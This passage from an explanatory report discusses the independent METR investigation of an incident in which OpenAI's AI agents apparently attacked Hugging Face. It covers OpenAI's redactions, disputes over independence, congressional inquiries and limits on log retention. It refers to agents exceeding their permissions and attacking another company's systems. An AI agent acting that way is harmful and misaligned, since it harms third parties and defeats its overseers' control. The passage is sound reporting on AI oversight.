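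OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, except a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, so the investigators had to paraphrase the rest. They marked redactions in the text where they and OpenAI could agree on the wording. According to a statement on the first page, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from these redactions. The statement is a useful safeguard because it was meant to alert readers if OpenAI had removed something important without agreeing to describe it.

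The terms were more open than in some earlier work. METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's tests of whether criminals could retrain one of its downloadable models for dangerous uses. For that review, METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its post to OpenAI for approval.

### The dispute over independence

Common Dreams, a news site, quotes two experts, Arnold and Llerena, who say that, as far as they know, everyone who examined the incident did so "at OpenAI’s discretion and with its consent". They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony and could work with outside groups such as METR. Heidy Khlaaf, who left OpenAI in 2021 and is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, rejects the argument that trade secrets justify the limits on access. She says inspectors already get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about their intellectual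 property.

Members of Congress have also objected. Texas congressman Greg Casar wrote in a letter that OpenAI's answers to his questions were insufficient because the company didn't release the logs he had asked for (Casar, 2026). Senator Josh Hawley, who has opened an inquiry, wrote that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" about the incident, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack*. Blumenthal asked whether OpenAI had restricted the information available to the outside investigators.

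OpenAI's report left out the exact prompt given to the agents and contained no code, whereas Hugging Face had published specific lines of code and evidence from its systems (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

METR defends the arrangement partly on the grounds that it worked. The investigators took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI gave them the agents' transcripts and supplied more when they pointed out gaps. Wijk and colleagues call this an excellent precedent for independent investigations.

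METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and the investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in. They say this pressure affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, but that they stand by their claims and conclusions. A company can influence a report without demanding changes, because it can refuse the next visit.

The objections about scope seem stronger than those about redaction. The investigators had enough material to reach useful conclusions about the agents, and they explained where that material was weak. But the agreement excluded most questions about OpenAI's conduct, such as whether its safeguards were adequate and it responded properly to early warnings. The public has mainly OpenAI's account of these matters. Hawley's complaint and the statement on the report's first page can both be right, since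 the statement covers only what mattered to the investigators' conclusions.

Publishing the logs Casar requested could cause new harm, because raw transcripts from July could contain stolen credentials, working attack code and other people's data. That risk justifies showing them to a congressional committee or regulator in private, but not refusing all access. The AI Act already lets authorities demand logs from providers of high-risk systems.

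Even with legal powers, investigators could not recover deleted records. In January 2024, a panel came off an Alaska Airlines jet in flight. The US National Transportation Safety Board could compel evidence from everyone involved, but it got no cockpit recording of the accident because the recorder kept only the last two hours and nobody had switched it off in time. A federal body for AI incidents would have the same problem with logs that are kept for only 30 days. It would need the power to order companies, and the services their agents had used, to stop deleting records as soon as it opened a case.
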